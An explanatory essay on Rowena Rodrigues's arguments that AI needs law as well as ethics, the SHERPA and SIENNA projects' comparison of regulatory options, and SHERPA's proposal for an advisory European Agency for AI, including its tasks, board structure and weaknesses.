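# Rowena Rodrigues, the SHERPA project and the proposal for a European AI agency

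## Who is Rowena Rodrigues, and why did she argue that AI needs law as well as ethics?

Rowena Rodrigues is a researcher in the law and ethics of new technologies. From 2018 to 2021 she worked on two EU-funded projects, SHERPA and SIENNA, for Trilateral Research, a research company in London. She led SHERPA's work on regulating artificial intelligence, which produced a proposal in October 2020 for an independent European Agency for AI. She was Senior Research Manager at Trilateral when SIENNA held its final conference, and was still affiliated with the company when Stahl, Schroeder and Rodrigues (2023) published *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of case studies that grew out of SHERPA.

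Rodrigues made her case for law in two 2020 papers. She wrote one with Anaïs Rességuier, a colleague at Trilateral, about what goes wrong when ethics is used in place of law. In the other, which she wrote alone, she surveys the legal problems that AI raises and considers who suffers from them.

### SHERPA and SIENNA

SHERPA, short for "Shaping the ethical dimensions of smart information systems", ran from 2018 to 2021 under Bernd Stahl of De Montfort University in Leicester. "Smart information systems" was the project's name for systems that combine AI with big data analytics. These systems find patterns in very large stores of data and use those patterns to sort people, predict events or make decisions. Bank software that scores loan applicants is an example.

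Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time, funded SHERPA and SIENNA. The Ethics Blog, run by a research-ethics centre at Uppsala University, put the EU's total investment in these two projects and a third, PANELFIT, at €10 million. SHERPA had 11 partners in six European countries, drawn from universities, companies, civil society, the arts, ethics committees and technical standards bodies.

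CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, sets out SHERPA's work plan. The project would begin with case studies, scenarios and artworks to make the ethical problems visible. Next would come interviews, a large online survey and a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's answers in between. The partners would then write a workbook on responsible development, draw up technical and regulatory options, have focus groups rank them, and campaign for the best. The plan already gave "terms of reference for a regulator" as an example of a regulatory option, before anybody at SHERPA had compared the alternatives.

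SIENNA covered a wider field, including human genomics, human enhancement, and AI and robotics. Rodrigues wrote the study of UK law for SIENNA's *Analysis of the legal and human rights requirements for AI and robotics*, which compared 12 countries inside and outside the EU. Later Siemaszko, Rodrigues and Slokenberga (2020) led the project's *Recommendations for the enhancement of the existing legal frameworks*, with Rodrigues in charge of the part on AI and robotics. The two projects overlapped in people and subject. In May 2020 Rodrigues, Rességuier, Stahl and three colleagues sent the European Parliament joint comments on a draft report about the ethics of AI. Three weeks later Rodrigues and Rességuier helped write SIENNA's response to the Commission's consultation on its White Paper on AI.

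### Who makes EU law, and what binds

The European Commission is the EU's executive, which proposes laws and monitors how the member states apply them. The Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, where ministers from the member states sit, amend the Commission's proposals and normally have to agree on a text before it becomes law. An EU agency is a body set up under EU law for a particular task, such as cybersecurity. It is separate from the Commission and has its own legal personality, budget and management.

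Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists the legal acts the EU's institutions may adopt. A regulation binds everyone it covers and applies directly in every member state. A directive sets a result and leaves each state to choose how to reach it. A decision that names its addressees binds only them. Recommendations and opinions are not binding.

Lawyers call binding rules hard law. Siemaszko and colleagues use "soft law" to mean the non-binding texts of law-making bodies, such as resolutions, guidelines and communications. By that definition, a code of AI principles that a company writes for itself is not even soft law, because it doesn't come from a public authority. Rodrigues and Rességuier were mainly criticizing such codes.

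### What the "teeth" of ethics are

By 2020, governments, companies and professional bodies had published dozens of sets of AI principles. In *AI ethics should not remain toothless!*, Rességuier and Rodrigues (2020) argued that the field had confined itself to this format. They wrote that lists of principles are easy to manipulate, especially for industry, and that using ethics as a substitute for law risks ethics being abused.

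This abuse is usually called ethics washing. A company announces principles, then points to them when legislators consider binding rules and argues that voluntary self-regulation is enough. The rules then come late, weak, or not at all. Meanwhile, nobody outside the company can hold it to its promises, and people harmed by its products have nowhere to complain. For these reasons, Siemaszko and colleagues doubted that voluntary measures would be enough. They also pointed to the history of internet regulation and quoted the lawyer Paul Nemitz, who argued that many of the firms now building AI had already shown that they needed "the hard hand of the law".

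*The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) cites Rességuier and Rodrigues and gathers several cases as evidence. In 2019 Google announced an outside council to review its projects against its AI principles, but gave the council no power to veto or halt any of them. In an experiment with software engineering students and professional developers, telling participants to consider their profession's code of ethics made no discernible difference compared with a control group. In interviews at five companies developing AI, everyone said that ethics was important but that their own development practices took no account of it.

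The Google case fits the argument well because it concerns who has power over whom. The experiment tests only whether reading a code of ethics changes what engineers do. Five companies are a small sample. None of the three shows that a law failed because companies had published principles, which is the hardest part of the ethics-washing charge to prove. The EU proposed its binding AI Act in April 2021, after several years in which many guidelines were published. Companies may still have used their principles to delay or weaken the Act, but the principles did not stop the EU from proposing it.

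As Pär Segerdahl of the Uppsala centre explains it, Rességuier and Rodrigues object to a "law conception of ethics", in which ethics is a code and being ethical means complying with it. The phrase goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, whose 1958 essay "Modern Moral Philosophy" the paper cites. AI principles follow the same pattern without a court or a police force behind them, which makes them poor law. They are also poor ethics, because people who work from a fixed list look for what is already on it. So the "teeth" in the paper's title are not penalties to go with the principles.

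In Segerdahl's summary, Rességuier and Rodrigues want ethics to constantly renew our ability to see the new. AI keeps producing situations that nobody had in mind when the principles were written, such as new uses of robots, new ways for governments and companies to watch people, and new forms of dependence on machines. For example, the maker of a companion robot for elderly people might check it against privacy, fairness and transparency and pass it on all three, without anyone having asked what happens to a lonely person who comes to rely on it. Rességuier and Rodrigues think ethics is good at asking that sort of question, and they want ethicists to do so in close collaboration with social scientists.

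The task of law is therefore to compel people to act, while ethics helps them notice new harms. Munn took up mainly the part about compulsion and cited the paper under the heading "Toothless principles", where toothless means without consequences. Rességuier has also stressed that part. In *Developing research ethics for AI*, her slides for a 2023 workshop, Rességuier (2023) listed the paper among works on the misuse of AI ethics to limit regulation. But reading it only as a demand for enforcement misses why Rességuier and Rodrigues keep ethics at all. The argument also has a weakness, because noticing a harm does not stop it. An ethicist who spots a new harm still needs a legislator, a regulator or a court to act on it, and the better ethicists get at spotting harms, the more they depend on others who have the power to act.

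### Ten issues, and who is exposed to them

The second paper turns to the law itself. Rodrigues (2020), in *Legal and human rights issues of AI*, surveyed ten issues:

- algorithmic transparency, meaning whether anyone can find out how a system reached its result
- cybersecurity vulnerabilities
- unfairness, bias and discrimination
- lack of contestability, where people have no way to challenge a decision
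- legal personhood, the question whether an AI system could hold rights and duties of its own
- intellectual property, for instance who owns what a system produces
- adverse effects on workers
- privacy and data protection
- liability for damage
- lack of accountability

For each, she set out what existing solutions cover and what they leave open. International human rights treaties do not mention AI, but she argued that they are relevant to most of the ten.

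The idea of vulnerability unifies the survey. Lawyers list issues by field of law, and a reader of such a list may not notice that several of the issues affect the same people. A person who has little money, little education or a history of being discriminated against is more likely to be subject to an automated decision about benefits, less likely to understand it and less able to challenge it. Rodrigues used the idea of vulnerability, as Segerdahl reports, to show more clearly where AI challenges human rights, and to direct remedies towards reducing harm, making vulnerable communities more resilient and addressing the causes of their vulnerability.

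Rodrigues had already examined the UK law on bias, for example, in a study for SIENNA, *Law, AI and robotics* (Rodrigues, 2019), which described the law as of December 2018. The UK then had no legislation specific to AI and robotics in general, so someone rejected for a job by a biased program would have had to rely on older or broader statutes. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination, and the Human Rights Act 1998 applies if the bias affects a right it guarantees. Data protection law (the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the UK's Data Protection Act 2018) could help the claimant understand the data behind the decision and so build a case.

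This is a fair amount of protection on paper, but a claimant must first suspect discrimination, and a rejection from an opaque program gives no hint of it. The data protection rules on automated decisions cover only those based "solely" on automated processing, so they may not apply to a firm that has an employee review the program's decision. The people most exposed are those about whom institutions make many decisions and who cannot easily go elsewhere, such as applicants for jobs, loans and benefits. Rodrigues also complained that the British debate centred on privacy and data protection and neglected other rights, including life, liberty and freedom of thought. She recorded calls to regulate police algorithms, which few forces were using yet.

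Still, Rodrigues did not favour new laws for their own sake. In the same UK study she recommended caution, for fear of "hasty and ill-considered regulation". In February 2021 SIENNA was still advising national governments against "jumping the gun" on new rules. Siemaszko and colleagues gave low priority to a new human rights treaty on AI and robotics, and thought it was the wrong time to create a special legal status for autonomous systems.

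They were more impatient about the EU, where they called the need for common governance standards urgent. SIENNA's policy brief *Enhancing EU legal frameworks for AI & robotics* (December 2020) recommended a default ban on using AI for racial profiling or the large-scale scoring of individuals, with strict controls on any use that remained. The brief started from the view that existing EU law on human rights, data protection and product safety applies to AI in principle, but with gaps. The case for law in this body of work is therefore mostly a case for enforcing and clarifying existing law, and for adding to it at the European level where it has gaps.

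### A defence of guidelines

Munn went further than Rodrigues. He called AI principles useless, and also dangerous because they divert money and expertise from better work, such as auditing systems or consulting the communities those systems harm. Björn Lundgren, a philosopher who had worked on both SHERPA and SIENNA, replied to Munn in *In defense of ethical guidelines* (2023). He does not cite Rodrigues, so some of his points may not apply to her argument.

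He mostly agrees with her about enforcement. He grants that guidelines have no force on their own, but he doesn't count this against them, because enforcement is a separate job for other means. He suggests that legislators could write hard law that leaves room for guidelines, and that companies could make binding public declarations to follow a given set and become liable if they don't. He also points to the CE marking, with which a manufacturer certifies that its own product meets important EU standards. This precedent is weaker than it looks because the state backs the self-certification. EU law requires the mark on the products it covers, and authorities can take falsely marked goods off the market.

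The real disagreement is over whether principles are a flawed format for ethics, as Rességuier and Rodrigues think, or a young one still in its "methodological adolescence", as Lundgren thinks. His example is SHERPA's own 2019 guidelines, which he co-wrote and which turn seven broad principles into more than 70 requirements. One requirement is that developers weigh a system's accuracy against how well people can understand it, with the note that accuracy may matter more in healthcare and explanation more in policing. This is far more usable than the bare word "transparency", but it is also more like law, and greater precision about known harms does not help anyone notice unknown ones. However, the guidelines also require developers to involve affected groups in reviewing a system, which might help reveal unknown harms.

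Fairness is the harder test. Suppose a bank's program predicts who will fail to repay, and failure is more common in one group than in another. Unless its predictions are perfect, the program can't satisfy every sensible measure of fairness at once, so somebody has to choose between them. Munn asks who gets to choose. Lundgren answers that guidelines should require the developer or user of the system to choose a measure, act on it and announce it, so that end-users can judge whether they want the product. He admits that this works less well where the available products are much alike.

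But the user of lending software is the bank. The applicant did not choose the software and may not know it exists, and Rodrigues's idea of vulnerability is meant to draw attention to people like her. The bank's announcement of how it defined fairness helps her only if she can take it to a court or regulator with the power to overrule the bank.

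## Which ways of regulating AI did SHERPA compare, and what did it recommend?

In the summer of 2019 Rodrigues and her colleagues at Trilateral set out to compare ways the EU could regulate smart information systems (SIS). They collected proposals from politicians, regulators, researchers, civil society groups and projects such as SIENNA, and published a preliminary list in SHERPA's *A scoping paper*. In the accompanying call for feedback, SHERPA's *Exploring regulatory options for SIS*, they asked readers to email Rodrigues by 20 September about which options were missing, which were unlikely to succeed, and what else the comparison should take into account. The team also wanted to know whether coercive or flexible rules would do more to build ethics and human rights into these systems.

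### How the comparison worked

The team adapted its criteria from regulatory impact assessment, a method governments use to estimate a rule's effects before adopting it. It also drew on the Commission's guidance on better law-making. The team refined the criteria after testing them on two options in July 2019. For each option, it planned to examine advantages, risks, obstacles to putting it into practice, examples of success and failure, and effects on the people and organisations concerned.

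The team finished a first version of its report in December 2019 and a revised one in July 2020. *D3.3 Report on regulatory options* (Rodrigues, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 2020) used "regulatory options" to mean proposals for laws, new bodies and other regulatory tools. It left out well-established legislation, which makes sense in a study of what the EU might do next. But as a result, the report did not compare new measures with better enforcement of existing ones, which was much of what Rodrigues had asked for elsewhere.

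### Three trends and five options

Trilateral summarised the findings for policymakers in a brief, SHERPA's *Moving forward on regulating AI and big data in Europe*. In the literature from 2017 to 2019 the team found three trends:

- wide agreement that AI needs regulation, whether soft or hard, and ideally above the national level
- proposals for a regulatory body, mainly with soft law powers
- calls to review existing law, and then to revise it or add instruments specific to AI

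Companies accepted that some regulation was necessary. They disagreed about whether to regulate themselves, share the job with the state or leave it to the state.

The brief highlights the benefits of five options. One is an EU taskforce of regulators from different fields, which would help them cooperate and clarify the law across the EU. In *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) warn that the taskforce would depend on its members' spare capacity and could duplicate existing agencies' work if its mandate were unclear.

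Common EU definitions would prevent the same program from counting as AI in one country and ordinary software in another, but they are hard to write. The Commission's 2020 White Paper described AI as technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power, which also describes much ordinary software. Stahl and colleagues thought this might be too broad, and expected any definition to need regular updating.

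Certification could increase trust in AI products. However, the checks it requires could burden small companies, and a certificate may falsely reassure people if nobody penalises companies that fail to meet its standards.

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision, often with some of the usual rules relaxed. This lets the regulator learn about the technology and adjust its rules sooner. The risk falls on the people who take part in the trial, perhaps without knowing it.

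Algorithmic impact assessments require an organisation to examine what its system may do to people. A bank, for instance, would have to work out which applicants its lending program is likely to turn down wrongly. This makes it easier to explain whether a decision is lawful and fair. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a bill in the US Congress, would have required such assessments. Stahl and colleagues report complaints that companies would not have had to publish them and that the bill did too little to make the assessors neutral. The bill also didn't specify how often a company had to repeat its assessment, and repeating it could be onerous for software that changes every few weeks.

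The team used a traffic-light scheme to turn its findings into advice. "Stop" means ending an activity or starting work to end it. "Watch" means moving carefully, doing more research and following developments. "Go" marks steps that policymakers could take at once. The brief also calls for a "smart mix" of law, ethics, standards and technical measures, and for especially secure AI where the risk to people's rights is likely and severe. It names children, minorities and the elderly, which fits Rodrigues's concern with vulnerability.

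### Seven proposals for a regulator

Stahl and colleagues reviewed seven earlier proposals for a regulator in an annex to their article, taking the assessments from the options report and a SIENNA study. They asked whether each proposal was feasible, sustainable (for example, supported by policy and market incentives) and future-proof (able to cope with changes in technology, policy and social demands).

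| Proposal | Proposer and year | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission to oversee robotics | Woodrow Hartzog and others, 2015 | Feasible and sustainable; possibly future-proof |
| EU Agency for Robotics and AI | European Parliament, 2017 | Too little detail to judge |
| "FDA for algorithms" (US) | Andrew Tutt, 2017 | Needs secure funding and deep expertise; exposed to deregulation |
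| EU taskforce of field-specific regulators | SHERPA's stakeholder board, 2019 | Depends on political will and the members' support |
| Digital Authority (UK) | House of Lords, 2019 | Powers unclear; depends on funding and independence |
| Regulator for online harms (UK) | UK government, 2019 | Too little detail on feasibility and sustainability; technology may outpace its codes |
| Network of national authorities | European Commission, 2020 | Feasible, sustainable and future-proof |

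The agency the Parliament proposed would have met a practical need, because the public cannot see any records that manufacturers keep of the autonomous systems they sell. A common register would work like vehicle identification numbers, which let a carmaker trace and recall faulty cars. The Commission considered a new agency unnecessary and set up an advisory group of experts instead.

Tutt, an American lawyer, wanted something much stronger. His model was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. The new agency would sort algorithms by their design, complexity and potential for harm, and keep some of them off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective. It could also restrict how companies used an algorithm and force them to disclose information.

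A proposal by Hartzog, a law professor, shows how the three tests work. Several US agencies regulate autonomous systems according to what each system is for, and they do so inconsistently. Hartzog wanted to give the main responsibility to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition. The annex rates this as feasible because the FTC already regulates many kinds of business, and as sustainable because it has policy support. On the third test the annex answers "possibly", because the FTC has adapted to new technologies since its creation in 1914 but has needed political will each time.

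But the same entry lists large gaps in the FTC's powers, so "feasible" here means that the FTC could do part of the job. It has no authority over federally regulated financial institutions, so it could not help someone wrongly refused a loan by such a bank's program. It also cannot approve medical devices, cars or aircraft.

The Commission's network of national authorities came out best of the seven, but the reasoning is weak. The annex cites existing European oversight and support from France and Germany as evidence that the network was feasible. For the other two tests, it mostly quotes the White Paper in which the Commission proposed the network, including the line that the rules "must leave room to cater for further developments". Those quotations describe what the Commission hoped to build and don't show whether the network would work.

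SHERPA judged only Hartzog's proposal and the Commission's feasible without qualification, and both would have built largely on existing authorities. The proposals for new bodies mostly lacked detail. This is more a reason to distrust vague proposals than to reject a new regulator, and SHERPA later wrote detailed terms of reference for one.

### What the experts preferred

SHERPA also put many of these options to a panel of experts in its Delphi study, which ran from July 2019 to October 2020. In *Delphi Study Report*, Santiago, Stahl and colleagues (2020) describe inviting 231 people and hoping for about 60 to answer. They received 41 usable responses in the first round, 26 in the second and 43 in the third. They offered a €10 voucher in the second round, but nobody claimed it. They suspected that responses were low because experts were tired of consultations, the second questionnaire was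 too long and the pandemic had left people with less time.

In the first round, respondents answered open questions. They proposed regulation more often than any other remedy, though none specifically mentioned a new regulator. In the second round, they rated 52 measures from 1 to 5 on whether they wanted the measure, whether it was possible in theory, and whether it was likely in practice. Each measure's overall score was the average of these three ratings. "Other" measures included education campaigns, investigative journalism, guidelines and codes of conduct.

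| Type of measure | Number | Desirability | Feasibility | Probability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | 18 | 3.70 | 3.31 | 2.79 | 3.26 |
| Technical | 8 | 4.34 | 3.56 | 3.29 | 3.73 |
| Other | 26 | 4.12 | 3.85 | 3.49 | 3.82 |

Regulation ranked last in every respect. Among the 18 regulatory measures, a new specialist agency for algorithmic safety ranked 14th, with a score of 3.07, and an EU taskforce or coordinating body ranked 15th, with 3.06. A national advisory body scored much higher, at 3.59.

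Only the 15 measures with the highest overall scores reached the third round, and none of them was regulatory. The 43 respondents in that round each chose up to three of these measures for immediate action. Methods for testing AI systems received 16 votes, guidelines and toolkits 13, and dialogue with stakeholders 10.

The scoring also favoured measures that were easy to carry out. High-level expert groups scored only 3.61 for desirability but advanced because respondents thought them feasible and likely. Better enforcement of existing human rights law scored 4.26 for desirability, the highest of any regulatory measure, but was eliminated. Santiago and colleagues similarly describe the result as a consensus on the "least common denominator". This only partly explains why regulation did badly, since regulatory measures also had the lowest average score for desirability. Some unpopular ideas,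 such as a compensation fund for robots, pulled that average down.

SHERPA kept the panel's emphasis on education, practical tools and dialogue, but departed from the panel by also recommending stronger EU regulation and an EU agency for AI, citing its other research. Santiago and colleagues write that the panel had rated all of these in round two, but none of the 18 regulatory measures was a general EU agency for AI. The closest were the algorithmic safety agency and the taskforce, and both did badly. The study therefore doesn't support the proposed agency, but it isn't clear evidence against it either.

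Interviews provided some support for an agency. *Report of Interview Analysis* (Iordanou, Christodoulou and Antoniou, 2020) covers six interviews about regulation, mainly with lawyers and policymakers. Most of the six wanted a new EU regulator, while others thought existing law was enough. One pointed out that many data protection authorities had lacked the money and staff to apply the General Data Protection Regulation properly, a problem that a new AI regulator could easily share. Six people are too few to outweigh the panel, so SHERPA's case for an agency has to rest more on its arguments than on a count of expert opinion.

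### A mandatory framework, and a warning about bad laws

In its final recommendations, SHERPA strongly favoured binding law. Its *Regulatory Framework* calls for mandatory EU rules detailed enough for developers and users to know their duties and for authorities to check compliance. SHERPA wanted binding rules because soft law does not settle who is liable for harm, and because member states were already writing their own, differing rules. Its recommendations website adds that protecting human rights and safety matters in itself, not only as a way to make AI "trustworthy".

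The framework would include enforcement both before and after a system goes into use. For example, the developer of a program that ranks job applicants might first have to assess whether it treats some groups unfairly. Once the program is in use, an authority could investigate how it works, and a rejected applicant could complain. Both stages are necessary because a program that passes its first check may behave differently with new data or in a new workplace.

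SHERPA wanted the framework to include:

- a European Agency for AI
- mandatory requirements for all or some types of AI with a high impact on society
- "risk alarms" to identify abuses in particular sectors, especially those affecting vulnerable groups
- ways to complain and obtain redress, built into systems from the start
- voluntary labels or certification
- bans or limits on some uses, with lethal autonomous weapons and mass biometric surveillance in cities as examples
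- measures against imbalances of power

The options brief was much more cautious. In it, SHERPA told policymakers to take seriously the possibility that regulation would fail, and that "reckless or casual and unconsidered" laws would make the risks of AI worse. SHERPA's *SIS and Security, Dual Use, and Misuse*, a web page that also introduces the brief, says that hard-hitting regulation could have unforeseen or chilling effects in such a fast-moving field. But by November 2020, SHERPA was urging the EU institutions, in *A European Agency for AI* (2020), to act "as fast as possible" and to open the agency even on a provisional or pilot basis. It cited growing EU investment in AI research and the spread of new systems, including some for dealing with COVID-19.

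The two positions are compatible up to a point. SHERPA had in mind an agency with mainly soft law powers, which could start small and correct its early mistakes because its opinions would not be binding. Mistakes in mandatory rules are harder to undo, because a company that has redesigned a product to meet a badly drafted requirement does not recover the cost when legislators amend it. SHERPA saw part of this problem and asked for broad consultation and for compliance costs that small and medium-sized companies could bear. Rules meant to reduce the power of the largest companies could increase it if only those companies can afford to comply.

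## What would the European Agency for AI have done, and could it have worked?

SHERPA's agency would have advised the people who make and enforce AI law, with mainly soft law powers of its own. Rodrigues, Santiago and colleagues (2020) first set out the plan in *D3.6 Feasibility of a new regulator and proposal for a European Agency*, published on 30 October 2020, with a third version in February 2021. They asked whether the EU or its member states needed a new regulator for AI and big data, how it would fit in with existing bodies, and what its terms of reference (the document that sets a body's purpose, tasks, structure and working rules) should be.

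The 2022 journal article lists Stahl first and Rodrigues second. Stahl and colleagues tied the agency to "human flourishing", a phrase they chose because it covers everything that might keep people from fulfilling their potential. They also compared the agency with the AI Board in the Commission's 2021 draft law. The article gives the agency almost the same tasks as SHERPA's November 2020 brief. It lists 13 instead of 12 only because it separates writing assessment criteria from monitoring how assessment schemes work.

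### Whom SHERPA consulted

The team drafted the terms of reference from its own research, then discussed them with SHERPA's stakeholder board on 23 March 2020. The board was a standing group of about 30 people from industry, civil society, policy and research, and 13 of them attended the meeting, which was held online because of Covid-19. They had already received the draft when the team asked its first question, whether the EU or its member states needed a new regulator at all. Sending the draft first encourages people to improve it rather than question the need for a new regulator.

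A focus group of five experts followed on 26 June. Nine people had filled in a questionnaire before the group met. One of them thought a new regulator undesirable because of the "fuzzyness of the target". This person wrote that everyone had worried about big data three years earlier, that the worry was now AI and big data, and that tomorrow it would have another name. Another respondent wanted to place the new body within an existing EU institution. A third warned that it could become too bureaucratic and said it should stay small.

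The team then revised the draft, drawing on the Commission's White Paper, a draft report from the Parliament and the remits of existing EU bodies. In August and September it interviewed ten experts, including policymakers, legal advisers, a member of parliament and people from industry and civil society. The six interviews that Iordanou and colleagues analysed may be among the ten. SHERPA's partners found interviewees through their own networks or by searching the web. The stakeholder board, project partners, colleagues and other interested people gave a last round of comments.

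Fewer than 40 people attended the two meetings, answered the questionnaire or gave an interview, even if nobody took part twice. A group like this can find faults and omissions in a draft, but it can't show how much support the agency had among Europe's regulators or companies, because many participants already had links to the project and nobody drew a representative sample. Stahl and colleagues also don't report how many of the 13 board members or ten interviewees wanted a new regulator. They call the agency's tasks "critical based on our research and stakeholder consultation", but the consultation is weak evidence for that claim.

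### The thirteen tasks

The 13 tasks fall into eight kinds of work.

| Kind of work | What the agency would do | Who could act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on law | Check whether existing laws work, recommend amendments, and advise public bodies on their ethical and human rights duties | Commission, Parliament, Council and national authorities |
| Red lines | Identify AI uses that violate human rights or seriously harm society | EU institutions |
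| Guidance | Explain legal concepts and regulatory issues | Anyone who applies or must follow the law |
| Enforcement benchmarks | Issue opinions and advisories on enforcing the law | Enforcement authorities |
| Risk alerts | Warn of risks to human life and health | National competent authorities |
| Conformity criteria | Write common criteria for assessing systems, and monitor assessment and certification schemes | Bodies that assess or certify systems |
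| Coordination | Help align national authorities' work, promote sandboxes, organise training and public dialogue, and avoid overlap with other EU programmes | National authorities and other EU bodies |
| International work | Promote the EU's approach at the UN, OECD and G20, and help shape technical standards | Governments and standards bodies |

The risk alerts are the closest the proposal comes to emergency action. Suppose a program that calculates drug doses made a dangerous error in a Spanish hospital. The Spanish authority could report it, and the agency could pass the warning to authorities in the other member states. Each would then decide what to do under its own powers.

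The agency would have written criteria for conformity assessment, which means checking that a product or system meets legal requirements. These would have included criteria for certifying that a system respects ethical requirements and human rights. Others, not the agency, would have used the criteria to check individual systems. Writing them would probably have been the agency's most influential task, because a company that wants a certificate has to meet the criteria even if they are not legally binding.

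Stahl and colleagues describe the agency as advisory and without authority to make rules. But they list "Decisions", which can be binding in EU law, among the documents it would adopt. None of the agency's 13 tasks includes a power to address such a decision to a company, so the word may come from the founding laws of other agencies, which the team had consulted.

The agency's soft law powers would have left final decisions to national authorities and the EU's legislators. This suited at least one SHERPA interviewee, who told Iordanou and colleagues that every country should have its own "final say".

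### Who would run it, and who would check it

A Management Board would have controlled the agency's work programme and budget and nominated an Executive Director to run the agency day to day. An Executive Board below the Management Board would have drafted the agency's opinions, guidelines and recommendations, and a secretariat would have supported both boards.

Three committees would have given the agency outside expertise:

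- a Scientific and Technical Committee, to keep its work scientifically sound
- an Advisory Committee with members from large and small companies and civil society, especially groups that represent vulnerable people
- a Conformity and Risk Assessment Committee, to write the assessment criteria and coordinate national authorities

The director could also have set up temporary expert groups on particular technical questions. A network would have linked the agency to national competent authorities and to EU bodies such as Europol, the European Banking Authority and the European Data Protection Board, where national data protection authorities work together. Each member state would have named one authority as its main contact.

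Stahl and colleagues' rule for appointing the Management Board is hard to follow. The Parliament and the Commission would appoint equal numbers of members, and the Council the "same number as the other two plus one extra", but the sentence then ends with "in equal number", which contradicts this. It is also unclear whether "the other two" means each of the other institutions or both together. If the Parliament and the Commission appointed two members each, the Council would appoint three on the first reading and five on the second.

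The second reading is more likely. The team consulted the founding regulation of ACER, the EU agency through which energy regulators cooperate. According to ACER's *Administrative Board Members*, the Commission and the Parliament each appoint two members and the Council appoints five. With five Council appointees rather than three, members chosen by national governments would have a majority. The article also says the Commission would be represented on the board without a vote. Presumably the members it appoints would vote as individuals and a separate Commission representative would only join discussions, but the text doesn't explain this.

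Other EU agencies form their boards differently. At the Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), for example, each of the 27 member states appoints one independent person, according to FRA's *Management Board*. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, appoints another, and the Commission has two representatives. SHERPA's proposed board could have been much smaller than FRA's and quicker to decide, but the EU's political institutions would have chosen every member.

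The Management Board would have had the final decision on adopting the agency's opinions, so a board that answered to governments could hold back an opinion that embarrassed one of them, such as one about software its police use. The article also gives the director the job of adopting opinions, without settling which of the two would prevail.

SHERPA said that real independence requires, for example, guaranteed funding, but neither its brief nor the article gives a budget, a source of income or a number of staff. This is a serious omission for a body with 13 tasks, three committees and contacts in every member state.

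The agency would have published an annual report with a separate section on its regulatory work, and an independent external auditor would have checked its accounts. Every five years the Parliament, helped by an independent expert, would have evaluated the agency's performance, published the findings and considered whether to change its mandate. If the Parliament no longer thought the agency justified, it could have consulted the agency and others and then proposed abolishing it. In practice, the Parliament would have had to ask the Commission to act, because normally only the Commission can propose EU laws.

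The review would also have needed a measure of success. Stahl and colleagues admit that it isn't clear how to measure progress in ethics, human rights or human flourishing, or how to tell whether an agency caused it. It would have been much easier for the Parliament to count the agency's opinions and training sessions than to find out whether fewer people suffered discrimination.

### A hiring system that rejects women

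A hypothetical case shows what the agency could and could not have done. A large employer buys software that ranks job applicants. The developer trained it on the employer's past hiring decisions, which favoured men. In one round, 500 men and 500 women apply, and the software puts 100 men (20%) and 40 women (8%) through to interview. One of the rejected women suspects the software is to blame.

She could not take her case to the agency, because its tasks do not include handling complaints from individuals. She would have to go to a court, an equality body or a data protection authority in her own country. The alert system would not cover her case either, since it deals with "direct or indirect risks to human life and health". If the possible health effects of being out of work counted as such a risk, almost any harm would set off an alert.

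The agency would instead handle the case through guidance and opinions. The national authority could ask it for advice, and the Executive Board would draft an opinion, perhaps after asking the scientific committee how to test such software. The Board might suggest a benchmark, for example that authorities should investigate whenever one sex's success rate is below 80% of the other's. Here the women's rate is only 40% of the men's, so the authority would have a clear reason to investigate. Authorities in other countries could find out through the network whether employers there use the same software, and could apply the same benchmark.

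The agency's conformity committee could also add a similar test to the criteria for certifying hiring software, which might catch other faulty products before anyone buys them. If similar cases kept appearing, the agency could recommend a change in the law or propose a red line.

The agency could not fine the employer or the developer at any stage, or order them to stop using the software. Its opinion would strengthen the national authority's case if that authority had such powers and wanted to use them, but if the authority was short of staff or disagreed with the opinion, the software would stay in use. The SHERPA researchers knew that this could happen, since one of their interviewees had warned about data protection authorities without enough money or staff.

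Some of the people SHERPA consulted had wanted more. Of the seven who answered the questionnaire item on what the regulator should do, three mentioned inspections, enforcement or audits. One respondent wanted audits in response to citizens' complaints, which is what the woman in this example needs.

### Arguments for the agency

Regulating AI takes technical, legal and ethical knowledge, and few authorities have all three. Stahl and colleagues argue that bringing them together in one body would help. In the hiring case, 27 national authorities would not each have to work out how to test the same software. An interviewee quoted by Iordanou and colleagues similarly said that the EU's own institutions sometimes struggle to understand the technical question under discussion. A common source of advice would also make it less likely that a system counts as lawful in one country and unlawful in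 another.

Two other arguments in the article support having some kind of regulator, but not SHERPA's agency in particular, because they rely on powers that SHERPA did not give it. One is that an independent regulator could demand to see an algorithm's technical details and then back the algorithm with a state guarantee. The other is that a regulator could protect human rights by requiring companies to assess the risks of their automated decisions.

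There is now a newer argument for making the agency independent of the Commission. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, warns that the Commission is under pressure to relax its enforcement of EU digital rules to avoid retaliation from the United States, and suggests giving some of the Commission's powers to an independent agency. But that agency would enforce the law, and its independence would protect decisions that cost companies money. SHERPA's agency would have made no such decisions, so independence would have protected only its advice.

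### Objections, and whether the design met them

The agency might have duplicated the work of the many authorities that already deal with AI in their own fields. The hiring case alone could involve data protection, equality and employment law. SHERPA proposed that the agency complement existing bodies, with the network keeping them in touch. This would have helped authorities avoid doing the same work twice, but it would not have settled disagreements. If the agency and the European Data Protection Board gave an employer conflicting advice about the same software, the article does not specify which advice the employer should follow. Stahl and colleagues wanted the Commission to carry out a full impact assessment to find gaps and overlaps before creating the agency. That is sensible, but it left partly unanswered whether the EU needed a separate agency.

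Mission creep is the risk that an agency gradually takes on work nobody intended it to do. SHERPA wanted a founding law with clear boundaries, and the five-yearly review would have given the Parliament a regular chance to enforce them. But Stahl and colleagues also wanted the agency to be able to change its own tasks to meet unforeseen needs, and to help update the definition of AI, on which its reach would depend. Updating the definition is a reasonable reply to the respondent who complained about a fuzzy target, because a fixed definition would soon be out of date. Still, an agency that can do both does not have clear boundaries. SHERPA could have addressed this risk by letting the agency propose such changes and leaving the decision to the EU's legislators.

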